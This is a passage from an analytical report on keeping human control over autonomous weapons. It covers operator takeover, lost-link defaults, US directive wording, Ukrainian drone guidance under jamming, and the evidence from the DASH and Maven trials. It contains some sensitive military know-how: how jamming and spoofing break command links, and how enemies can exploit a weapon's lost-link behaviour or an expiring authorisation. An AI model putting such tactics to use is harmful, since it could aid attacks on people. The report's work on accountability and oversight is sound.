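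Operators should have to accept control explicitly. In studies of cars, touching the brake counts as a takeover, but an operator might touch a weapon's controls by accident or out of alarm. A separate confirmation shows that the operator knows about the transfer, but not that they understand the scene. Testing their understanding with a long checklist would use up the time that the rule is meant to protect. One button, beside a line stating the weapon's mode and current target, is probably enough.

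The system should record who held control, from when, what the screen showed at the time, and when the operator was alerted. If software hands over an attack 2 seconds before impact and the operator presses "accept", a log without the alert time would show a person in control of a strike that no person could have changed. With the alert time, investigators could hold the commander or designer responsible for that handover, rather than the operator. The record would also show how often and how quickly operators take over, which the published accounts of the X-62A and the robotic vehicles do not.

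Finally, the weapon should by default not attack if an alert goes unanswered because the operator is asleep, overloaded or dead. A loitering munition can do this easily by circling until its time runs out, then disabling itself somewhere empty. The same default can apply when the radio link fails, although an enemy who can jam the link can then deliberately stop the weapon from attacking.

### A gun on a crewed ship

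The non-firing default is hardest to defend when the weapon protects people. In a hypothetical case, a ship's radar detects a missile 15 km away, flying at 300 metres a second, which will arrive in 50 seconds. Two of the system's sensors give conflicting readings, so it hands the decision to an officer, who needs 10 seconds to reorient and 20 to check. That leaves 20 seconds to shoot. If an island hides the missile until it is 8 km away, it arrives in under 27 seconds, before the officer has finished checking, and the crew may die if the gun holds fire.

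An absolute rule against firing by default is therefore too strict for this ship. But always attacking when an alert goes unanswered would endanger every airliner near a faulty sensor.

A commander can settle the question before the attack. For one night and one direction, the commander might authorise the gun to continue without an answer against anything that flies towards the ship within 30 metres of the sea at more than 250 metres a second. No airliner flies that fast so low, but friendly jets might, so their pilots would have to know which area to avoid. The measurements must also come from sensors that still work, because a faulty height reading could make a higher aircraft appear to meet the criteria. If an object did not meet them, such as an aircraft climbing away from an airport, the gun would still not fire without an answer.

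While holding fire, the ship can still turn or release decoys that draw a missile away. Neither requires anyone to know for certain what the object is. A captain who has these options loses less by waiting.

The risk to the crew's lives justifies this exception. If the same gun defends an uncrewed vessel sailing alone, holding fire risks only equipment, so the default can still apply.

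## Jammed and lost links

An operator can veto an attack or take over a weapon only while the communication link between them works. An enemy may break that link on purpose. Once the link is lost, nobody can tell the weapon what to do next, so its designers or crew must decide that before launch.

### How links break

An uncrewed weapon usually depends on radio to send video to its operator, receive commands, and calculate its position from navigation satellite signals. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency until the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. A spoofer transmits a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. Hills and buildings also block radio waves, and a drone often drops behind them in its final dive.

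Jamming works on the receiver, and the receiver for commands is on the weapon, which flies away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammers. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator and a jammer transmit with equal power, a drone 9 km from the operator and 2 km from the jammer receives the noise about 20 times as strongly as the commands, because (9 ÷ 2)² is about 20. At 10 km from the operator and 1 km from the jammer, the ratio is 100. Good antennas and coding let a radio work through a lot of noise, but a command link that has held for the whole flight may still fail just before the attack.

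An operator who loses the video can still send a stop command, but can't see whether the attack is wrong. If the command link fails instead, the operator may see a bus pull up beside the target but be unable to stop the attack. Under supervision with veto, the attack then goes ahead.

Losing satellite positioning makes it harder to keep a weapon within its authorised limits. Jamming leaves the receiver without a position, which the software can detect. Spoofing is worse because the receiver keeps reporting a plausible but false position. With a 3 km error, a munition authorised to search a 10 km square could search a town outside it while its log shows it inside. An alert operator might notice houses where the map shows fields, if the video still works.

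A stop command can get through noise that would destroy a video feed because it contains so little data. In an invented example, a video stream might need 2 million bits a second and a stop command only 100 bits in total. A transmitter that takes a full second to send those 100 bits puts 20,000 times as much energy into each bit as it could with video. Designers could therefore give a weapon a separate, slow channel for the stop command alone, so that an operator who lost the picture could still call off the attack as a precaution.

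### Six defaults

The table shows what a weapon can do after losing its link.

| Default | Military cost | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the attack | The target escapes, and the same jammer can protect it again tomorrow | Low, although an armed weapon is still in the air |
| Return to the crew | The mission fails, and the enemy may follow the weapon to its launch site | Low if navigation works, but a spoofed weapon may come down among civilians |
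| Loiter until the link returns | Fuel runs down while air defences have time to shoot | Low during the wait, higher if the weapon resumes its attack before anyone looks again |
| Self-destruct | The army loses the weapon | Fragments may hit people below |
| Continue to a target that a person chose | Small, unless the target has moved | Nobody can cancel the attack if civilians arrive or soldiers surrender |
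| Keep choosing targets within the authorised limits | Smallest at first, though decoys may use up the weapons | Highest, because no person checks the particular object or can call off the attack |

A weapon can combine several of these responses. It might continue its dive if the link fails in the last few seconds, but if the link fails earlier, it might loiter for five minutes and then disable itself over empty ground.

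When a weapon loses its link, the risk of letting it continue to a chosen target depends heavily on how far away it is. A small drone that locks on at 1,000 metres and flies at 30 metres a second arrives in 33 seconds. The operator's decision is then no older than a gun crew's decision to fire is when the shell lands. A larger drone that loses its link 20 km out and flies at 50 metres a second takes nearly seven minutes. By then the target truck may have left and another vehicle taken its place. For the longer flight, the weapon should have to confirm that it has found the same object, and break off if it can't.

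Enemies will also learn the default and exploit it. If drones go home when they lose contact, an enemy can protect a depot with a jammer as well as with a missile battery. If jamming makes a weapon choose its own targets, an enemy can jam it on purpose and set out decoys, or park real launchers beside a school. A weapon also can't reliably distinguish jamming from a hardware fault, so a broken antenna or loose cable may trigger a default meant for battle over friendly territory.

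### The American clause on lost communications

The clearest American rule on lost communications is no longer in force. It appeared in the original Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in November 2012, and applied to semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as a missile carried by a drone. Designers had to ensure that with "degraded or lost communications" such a weapon would not "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" unless an authorised human operator had already selected them. The department kept the rule when it amended the directive, but the current version, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), omits it.

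The clause allowed the first five defaults in the table and prohibited only the last, so a weapon didn't have to abort. Since a "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks, a weapon that had lost contact could choose among the tanks in a formation that an operator had selected.

| Weapon | 2012 directive, after a lost link | 2023 directive, after a lost link |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, on an uncrewed platform | May continue to targets an operator selected, may not choose others | The same limit, but it now follows only from the definition of "semi-autonomous" |
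| Operator-supervised, defending against fast or massed attacks | The clause did not apply | May keep choosing objects to attack, without senior review |
| Other autonomous weapons | The clause did not apply | May keep choosing, generally after senior review, within the time and area the commander intended |

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is a weaker safeguard than the 2012 clause was. It covers weapons "intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected, whereas the clause specified what had to happen when communications failed. If a software fault made a jammed drone pick a new target, the drone would have breached the clause, but its maker could still say it met the definition because nobody had intended this. A drone designed to choose its own targets under jamming has an autonomous mode, so it generally needs senior review.

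Under the 2023 rule, a weapon that can't finish within the intended time and area must break off or get new input. Without a link it can't get input, so its only option is to break off. Losing the link does not by itself trigger the rule.

The definition of operator-supervised weapons requires that operators be able to end an engagement even when the weapon fails, and the directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. Read literally, the definition excludes a gun that its supervisors can reach only by a radio link that an enemy can jam, but includes one wired to a console on the same ship. The Department may not interpret the definition this way. But the exemption from senior review also covers networked defences some distance from the base they protect, and those may well depend on radio.

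Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects to another deletion. The 2012 text warned of failures leading to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". An official explained the change by saying that the word "control" had caused confusion. This deletion matters less than the lost clause, because the new text still requires protection against unauthorised people interfering with a weapon.

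The directive may change again soon. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised text seems to have appeared by early December. The American senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern in a letter to the defence secretary that a rapid update could make it harder for commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. An update would be a good opportunity to restore the 2012 clause and extend it to autonomous weapons, at least by requiring designers to state what each weapon does when its link fails.

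### The Geneva wording and Turkey's reading

In its December 2025 draft, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems put "and/or" between timely deactivation and self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A state that relied on "or" could offer a radio command as its only way of deactivating the weapon, and that command would work on a test range but fail under jamming in battle. "And" would also have required an on-board mechanism, which needs no radio link.

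The draft didn't define the mechanisms, but the 1996 protocol on mines uses similar terms. In that protocol, a self-neutralising mine contains a device that makes it inoperable, and a self-deactivating mine becomes inoperable because a component such as a battery runs out. Unlike a mine in the ground, a munition that becomes inoperable in the air will fall, possibly with its explosive intact, so the choice of mechanism also affects the people underneath.

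Before the final report was adopted, Turkey put on record its reading of paragraph 36D of the draft. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Turkey understood the paragraph to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". On this reading, a weapon that has lost its link may keep operating as long as it stays within those parameters.

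Navigation is the easy case, since nobody needs to approve a detour around a jammer. Self-protection is harder because it could mean either dodging a missile or attacking the jammer, which might be on the roof of an apartment block. Turkey's reading allows the attack if the commander's limits cover jammers as a type of target. The 2012 American clause would have forbidden it for a semi-autonomous weapon on a drone, unless an operator had already selected that jammer.

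### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shown on a large scale what happens when drones lose their links to their pilots. Both armies depend on first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using live video from the drone. Jammers that once protected only the most valuable equipment have become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles, according to The Christian Science Monitor. In July 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the hit rate of most FPV units had fallen to between 30% and 50%, and to as little as 10% for new pilots, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that drones operated by AI could reach hit rates of about 80%.

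At a 40% hit rate, an army needs an average of two and a half drones for each hit, and at 80% it needs one and a quarter. But the 80% was a forecast by an official of a country at war, not a count of hits. Neither figure shows how often the drones hit the right target, because a drone that flies into a civilian van may well count as a hit.

Automatic terminal guidance spread as a way to counter jamming. Trench Art, a newsletter, dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range FPV drones and to 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Video that Russian forces intercepted from a Ukrainian drone shows it locking on and continuing after it lost its signal (Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*).

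A pilot who goes by Mex described a 20 km strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025). His account is good evidence that guidance solves the problem of aim, but guidance does not help identify the target. If the apparent tank had been a tractor, the software would have steered the drone to it just as accurately.

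Other software replaces satellite positioning. Ukraine's defence ministry describes drones that compare the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* also describes drones that navigate by landmarks. False satellite signals can't mislead this method, so it also helps to keep a weapon inside its authorised area. It presumably works less well over snow, open water or a town that shelling has flattened since the satellite photographed it.

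### Staying connected by cable

Radio jamming doesn't affect fibre-optic drones, because their video and commands travel as light through a thin glass fibre that the drone unwinds behind it. StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Attack Drones Outclass Russian Models* puts their share at 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones, though outsiders can hardly check these figures.

The fibre can snag on a branch or break, its weight reduces how much explosive the drone can carry, and its length limits the drone's range. But the pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment. If the StrategyPage figures are even roughly right, two armies under heavy jamming have chosen on a large scale to keep a person connected to the drone. The American directive doesn't cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so it probably wouldn't apply to a fibre-optic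 drone that a pilot flies all the way to the target.

### Whether machines are already choosing

Fibre-optic cable is impractical for controlling a weapon 200 km away, and the strongest hint that machines are selecting targets comes from weapons with about that range. An unnamed defence source told Janes (2026), a publisher of military reference works, that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months of 2026, or about 110 a day. The source said most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes itself describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

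This doesn't confirm that the munitions selected their targets. "AI targeting" could mean that software searched an area and picked a vehicle, or that it locked on to a vehicle an operator had pointed out. The Ukrainian ministry's account is similarly ambiguous, because software that identifies military equipment in live video may present possible targets to a person or choose one itself. Like the reports about Russia's V2U, these accounts are better evidence of what the equipment can do than of whether a person or the software chose the target.

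Even a clear rule that a person must select each target would not let outsiders tell whether a person had selected a particular one. Just Security notes that some weapons are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. When the link to such a weapon fails, it still follows its software, so an investigator would need to know which lost-link setting was active at the time.

### Trials under electronic attack

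The best-known trial of ground robots under jamming is TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment). Australia, Britain and the United States ran it under AUKUS, their security partnership, in late 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. They aimed to find and fix weaknesses in autonomous systems under heavy electronic warfare, according to US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024).

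In one trial, British and American vehicles stood in for autonomous launchers and other uncrewed ground vehicles, with missions that included long-range strikes. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) reports that they carried no weapons. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers aimed at their optical sensors, and interference with their positioning and timing. The UK government said that the aim was to understand how robust the systems were, and that the vehicles completed many missions, such as scouting a route.

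The three governments announced no results about human control. A robot that finishes its route under jamming is robust, but perhaps nobody could have stopped it on the way. To measure human control, the testers would have had to send stop commands at random moments during the electronic attacks and record how many arrived in time. They could also have recorded how long operators took to realise that a position on their map was false, and whether each vehicle then followed its planned default.

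Newer trials have also concentrated mostly on the machine. IEEE Spectrum reports that Ukrainian soldiers tested the Ghost Dragon, a drone made by the Estonian company KrattWorks, in Estonia in 2024. When testers cut off command data to the Gripen fighter, the pilot on board could still take over without a radio. The 2023 American directive requires tests against realistic enemy countermeasures and a demonstration that operators can exercise judgement. It would be more useful to require both in the same test, with an operator trying to stop a wrong attack while somebody jams the link.

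### How often a veto would work

A veto under jamming succeeds only if the link is up, the operator notices the error, and the stop takes effect in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that the link is up 70% of the time, the operator notices 80% of errors, and 60% of stops take effect in time:

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.336

Of every 100 wrong attacks, the operator has a link for 70, notices 56 of those and vetoes about 34. The other 66 or so go ahead, even though the success rates for the three steps (70%, 80% and about 60%) might each sound acceptable in a briefing.

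Even 34% is too high if the figure for link uptime is an average over the whole flight. Suppose the flight lasts 100 minutes. The link works for the first 60 minutes but for only 10 of the last 40, when the weapon is near the enemy and makes all its attacks. The link is up for 70% of the flight but only 25% of the attack period. The veto then works in 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.60, or 12%, of cases.

Jamming also affects the other two figures, because noise too weak to break the link can still blur the picture and delay commands. If the operator notices only half the errors in a blurred picture, and only 40% of the stops arrive in time, the result is 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 5%. Multiplying is still correct if each figure is measured at the moments of attack and counts only the cases that passed the step before. Otherwise the result can also be too low. For example, if the 60% already accounts for stops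 that failed because the link was down, multiplying by 70% counts those failures twice.

Links fail together because armies jam hardest when they are under attack. Russia has even fitted jammers to the rear of some of its Shahed-type attack drones to disrupt the interceptors that chase them, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones*. A senior Ukrainian official played down the modification, and an American analyst thought the early results were mixed. But where the jammer works, an interceptor's link gets worse as it approaches the target, just when its pilot most needs to see clearly what it is about to hit.

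Jamming can cut the links to a whole group of weapons at once. If each of twelve munitions had an independent 30% chance of losing its link, all twelve would be out of contact at once about one time in 1.9 million. If one jammer covers the whole search area, the chance is close to 30%. A commander who expects to lose contact with three or four munitions may lose contact with all twelve.

### Whether jamming makes autonomy necessary

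The military argument for autonomy under jamming is that an enemy with a transmitter can defeat any weapon that works only while its operator can reach it, so an army whose weapons don't need the link will win. In *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, Horowitz lists greater autonomy to avoid Russian jamming among the innovations that helped Ukraine reverse recent Russian gains. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who also studied automation bias, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that American policy doesn't require a human in the loop. The United States could therefore, in principle, act on the argument without changing its rules.

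A related argument for autonomy is speed. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". People often confuse this argument with the one about jamming, but the two call for different answers, because a fibre-optic cable can protect a link from jamming without giving the operator more time to think.

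The Ukrainian evidence supports letting drones fly autonomously more than letting them choose targets. When jamming breaks the link in the last kilometre, a person has usually selected the target already, and the drone only has to reach it. Even if the link breaks a hundred kilometres earlier, a person can already have selected a fixed target, such as a refinery or a bridge, from satellite images, so the drone still doesn't need to choose one.

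The argument for autonomy is strongest for mobile targets that nobody can locate in advance. An air-defence vehicle that moves every 20 minutes, deep behind a belt of jammers, is out of reach of a fibre-optic drone and may be gone before a weapon with fixed coordinates arrives. An army that can't attack it may lose aircraft and their crews while waiting for a better radio. A weapon that can search for the vehicle by itself has a real military advantage here.

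But once the link is lost, the operator can no longer correct a mistake, so a commander who expects jamming should set tighter limits than one who expects a good link. Necessity may justify sending the weapon, but it doesn't justify letting the weapon search a larger area or attack more kinds of vehicle than it would be allowed to with an operator watching.

### Authorisations that expire

Under jamming, the most important limit is on time, because a commander who can't reach a weapon can't withdraw permission to attack. With an expiring authorisation, the weapon may attack only until a set time. After that, it must abort, return or disable itself unless a person renews the permission.

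The right length depends on how quickly the facts can change. Suppose an operator selects a launcher on a truck that can drive at 40 km/h, and then the link fails. The table shows how far the truck could have driven and how large an area the weapon would have to search to be sure of finding it.

| Time since a person last saw the truck | Greatest distance | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 km² |
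| 3 minutes | 2 km | 13 km² |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² |

The area where a moving truck could be grows with the square of the time since a person last saw it. After one minute, the weapon is looking for a particular truck close to where the person saw it. After ten, it is searching an area larger than many cities, and any similar truck could match, so the operator has in effect chosen a type of vehicle rather than a single one. Permission to continue to a chosen truck should therefore lapse within a few minutes, unless the weapon has kept the truck in view the whole time. Trucks keep mostly to roads, so a commander with a good map could justify a somewhat longer limit.

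For a fixed target, how long a permission to strike lasts after the link is lost should depend on the traffic around the target, because a bus could drive onto a bridge after a person has approved the strike. A permission that is reasonable at 3 a.m. may be far too long at 8 a.m. Over empty sea, it could last for hours.

The clock that times the weapon's permission has to be on board, and it shouldn't be set by navigation satellites, since a spoofer could then turn it back and extend the permission. The weapon should also shrink its search area as its position becomes less certain. If its navigation drifts by up to 50 metres a minute without satellites, it should stay at least 500 metres inside the boundary after ten minutes.

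A message renewing a permission contains very little data, so it can get through jamming that stops video. This makes it tempting for operators to renew without looking. A renewal should require a recent picture of the target or the area, from the weapon or another source. It also needs a code that the enemy can't forge; otherwise, a spoofer could prolong an attack that its commander wanted to end.

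A time limit on permission has a serious drawback: an enemy can jam the link until the permission runs out. If the limit is five minutes, five minutes of jamming may save the launcher. An army can reduce this risk by sending a second munition, relaying the signal through another aircraft, or attacking the jammer, which gives away its position by transmitting. Sometimes none of these will work and the launcher will survive.

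Commanders will be tempted to set a 24-hour limit for every weapon, which would satisfy the rule without serving its purpose. Requiring them to record their reason for the chosen length would make this harder, because others can check a reason such as "the target area is empty until dawn". The software must not extend the limit when the link fails. If a munition gets five minutes with a good link and thirty without one, the enemy can lengthen the attack by jamming the link.

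## What trials show about performance in war

Armies use figures from trials to decide how many proposals one operator can check, or how long a weapon may search after losing its link. Those figures are useful only if combat would produce roughly the same ones. A trial can leave out much of war and still be a good guide if it keeps the conditions that affect how often people catch a machine's mistakes in time.

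### When a trial result carries over to combat

Trials tend to differ from combat in at least eight conditions that matter. The table shows each difference and how it is likely to bias a finding about human control.

| Condition | Common difference in a trial | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo | Proposals arrive more slowly or more evenly | Control looks better than it would be |
| Duration | Runs last an hour, not a twelve-hour shift | Better, because operators have not yet stopped expecting errors |
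| Fatigue | Operators have slept | Better |
| Enemy deception | Nobody is trying to fool the sensors | Better |
| Target mix | Few civilian objects, or far more machine errors than usual | Better, because the software has fewer chances to go wrong or the operators stay unusually alert |
| Stakes | Nobody can die | Unclear |
| Communications | The links work | Better |
| Crews | Picked crews who know the software, or newcomers who don't | Better with picked crews, worse with newcomers |

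Real danger can make operators more careful than they are in a trial, or less. An operator who knows that no one will be hurt in a trial may approve attacks carelessly, but would check more thoroughly in a war. A crew that fears for its own life, however, may see an attack that isn't happening, as the crew of the Vincennes did. A trial therefore probably overstates the restraint that an air-defence crew would show in war. For a drone operator far from the front, it could overstate or understate that restraint.

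The mix of targets in a trial can make software look much more reliable than it would be in war. Suppose, with invented figures, that software flags 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 2% of ordinary trucks. In a trial with 50 launchers and 50 trucks, it makes about 48 correct proposals and 1 wrong one. In a district with 10 launchers and 1,000 trucks, the same software makes 9 or 10 correct proposals and 20 wrong ones. About two-thirds of its proposals are now wrong, but the army trained its operators in a trial where they could safely approve almost every one.

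Software can also get worse without warning. Major General Daniel Simpson of the U.S. Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that did well in perfect conditions but badly after a subtle change, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program estimated its success rate at 90%, but the true rate was about 25%. An operator who saw that estimate would have had good reason to trust the program when they shouldn't.

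Testing each condition separately doesn't show how a crew will perform when conditions combine. A crew that copes with a blurred picture when rested, and with a clear picture when tired, may not cope with a blurred picture when tired.

### The DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force has run the best-publicised recent trials of people and software working together quickly. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, programmers spend up to two weeks writing tools for battle managers, the airmen who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The software proposes what to do and people decide. The experiments show how quickly machines can give people proposals to judge, although the tools are not autonomous weapons.

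| Experiment | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Work out which actions against an object are possible, permissible and desirable | Decisions seven times as fast with software | Machine errors on a par with human ones |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best available weapon for a target | About 8 seconds for software, 16 minutes for people | Error rates similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid |
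| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write a whole course of action | Under 1 minute for software, about 19 for people | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one, according to one officer | No figures |

In at least one of these trials, DASH 1, the order of events favoured the software. American and Canadian battle managers first fought a simulated battle without help and then faced similar scenarios with the new tools (Henley, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, 2025), so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Giving half the crews the software first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the software. The same doubt applies to MASH, which chained several tools together. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force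 combine multiple AI tools* (2026), an officer compares his team's speed with the software to its speed without it a week earlier.

Published figures for how much faster software was than people in DASH 2 vary widely with the method of counting. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said the software was sixteen times as fast in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude recalls that the software produced ten plans in about 8 seconds while people produced three in 16 minutes. That is 120 times as fast per batch and 400 times as fast per plan, which is presumably how Breaking Defense (2025) arrived at "about 400 times". These figures measure output and don't show how long a person needed to decide whether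 a plan was any good.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in one hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). A person who tried to read 6,000 solutions in that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. If 70% were valid, as with one company's tool, 1,800 would be invalid. In practice, battle managers look at the top of a ranked list, so their control depends heavily on how the software ranks the solutions. As an example of an error that a person could miss, Claude described a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon to a target under cloud. He concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

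The most striking result is from DASH 3, where 97% of the best software tool's plans were workable, against 48% of those made by typical battle managers (Henley, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain took part alongside seven software teams. The best of several tools will look good partly by luck, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. Henley does not name the judges who decided which plans were workable or say how many plans they judged. In DASH 2, the performance data were collected by the 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit that helped to run the experiment. If the judges in DASH 3 were also insiders and knew which plans came from software, that could have influenced their scores.

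Ohlund listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people problems outside their training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and pressed them for solutions within an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, and people forgot much of it. The company behind the 97% tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative documents so that its software could use them. In a real war, the data would arrive in whatever state the units sent it.

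So DASH 3 probably understates how well experienced staff would do on familiar problems and overstates how well the software would do with messy data. It is still good evidence that software can draft plans quickly when people are overloaded and the data are clean. Ohlund goes further and sees potential to make military decisions much faster and more accurate. But he acknowledges that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in making a plan that a force can carry out.

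The experiments left out much of what makes control difficult. Test runs in DASH 2 lasted 45 minutes, often with programmers sitting beside the battle managers. In DASH 3, the organisers simulated weather through announcements, such as the closure of an airfield. The organisers say in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that they are not focused on bandwidth, so the sprints provide little evidence about lost links. "Viable and tactically valid" doesn't mean lawful. Ohlund lists risk, fuel, time and routes among the factors the DASH 3 tools accounted for, but not civilians.

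Later scenarios are harder. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes rules of engagement that changed during the runs and an Air Force laboratory that measured each run as it happened. The changing rules improve the test because an operator has to notice when a plan that was acceptable ten minutes earlier no longer is. However, Henley gives no accuracy figures.

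No published DASH result shows how many bad plans the battle managers caught. Several managers came to trust the software more as the sprint went on. One lieutenant, who was sceptical at first, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Her trust may have been well founded, but no enemy was feeding the software false data, so she had little chance to learn when not to trust it.

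### Exercises with Maven

Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, is the source of the claim that 20 people using the Maven Smart System can match the Iraq war's targeting cell of more than 2,000. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) bases its account on interviews and a visit to one development exercise. Soldiers in the exercises find potential targets, filter out the unlawful ones, assign the rest to firing units and, in the final stage, fire live rounds at practice targets.

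The exercises were not a controlled comparison with the Iraq war, because the 2003 cell faced an enemy who moved and hid, while practice targets on a range do not hide behind schools or have families living next to them. Commanders judged progress by targeting efficiency, so the exercises are better evidence about labour and speed than about mistakes. The corps had also spent years shaping the software with the programmers. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates about 80,000 a year later, based on the manufacturer's growth claims. If that is right, most users are newcomers who had no part in building it.

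The speed figures are impressive but hard to compare. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, decisions that had taken up to five hours took one hour in an October 2021 exercise. An Army officer later told C4ISRNet that a "target pass" took less than a minute, but a target pass may well be only part of the process that had taken up to five hours.

Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. For a cell of 20, that allows 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander must all review the target, they get 24 seconds each. That might be enough to dismiss an empty field, but it is very little time to assess a building with people in it.

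Accuracy figures are scarcer. Press reports put Maven's software at about 60% correct identifications in tests, against 84% for the corps's human analysts, with worse results outside the desert terrain that dominated its training data. These percentages don't distinguish between overlooking a tank, which loses a target, and labelling a bus as a tank, which may kill its passengers. The software has also changed since. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm had deteriorated when the weather shifted, and that developers then improved it. The 90-day update cycle made this possible, but it also means a measured error rate can soon be out of date.

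Maven has since been given large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can answer analysts' questions and suggest courses of action. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that the U.S. Army has been trying out such models in exercises for several years, but that their effect on human thinking and decisions remains unexplored.

### The tempo of the Iran campaign

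CSIS writes that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, ten times what had been possible before. The admiral in charge and outside observers have made different claims about what AI did and what people did. The table lists these claims separately and draws partly on CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| Claim | Source | What remains open |
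|---|---|---|
| Humans always make the final decision on what to shoot | Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, on 11 March 2026 | How long they had and what they could check |
| AI shortens some processes from hours or days to seconds | Cooper | Which processes |
| 5,500 targets struck by 11 March | Title of a video of Cooper's update, cited by CSET | What counts as one target |
| More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a tenfold increase | CSIS | What the earlier capacity was, and how much of the increase came from software |
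| Maven was a key enabler of the tempo | Media reports, according to CSET | How many targets the software found |

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer if several teams worked at once. Fifty teams handling 20 targets each, for example, would have had 72 minutes per target. Analysts could also have done most of the work on fixed sites, such as airfields, months before the war. The later days are better evidence of how quickly people had to review targets, because as a campaign goes on, more of the targets are presumably new ones that people have had little time to examine. From the start of the war on 28 February to 11 March, the total was 5,500 targets, an average of about 460 a day.

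Cooper's statement is an official assurance that people approve attacks. CSIS adds that analysts can check and validate the labels Maven puts on objects, and concludes that the system can speed up decisions without reducing the quality of judgement. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the ability to check labels doesn't show how often analysts do so or how many wrong labels they find. There are no published figures for the time per target, the share of proposals that people refused or the number of strikes on the wrong object. Outsiders would need the records to settle the question, as they would for Israel's Lavender.

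Proper review of the targets at this tempo would have needed many people, a list prepared in advance, or both, but the tempo doesn't show that nobody did it. Human control may even have improved if the Pentagon has kept the staff that Maven made unnecessary and assigned them to check targets, but if it has let them go, a few tired people are making the decisions.

### What a clean record can prove

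A weapon can make no wrongful attacks in a trial and still have a high error rate. If its true rate of wrongful attacks is p and the engagements are independent, the chance of seeing none in n engagements is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance is 5%. For small rates, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Trial engagements | Wrongful attacks | True rate could still be as high as |
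|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 78% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The top row fits Scarlet Dragon in 2021. According to Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?* (2021), the Army planned to drop two live bombs on range targets that software had picked. Two hits would have shown that the chain from satellite to aircraft worked, which was reasonable to test, but they would have shown almost nothing about how often the software picks the wrong object.

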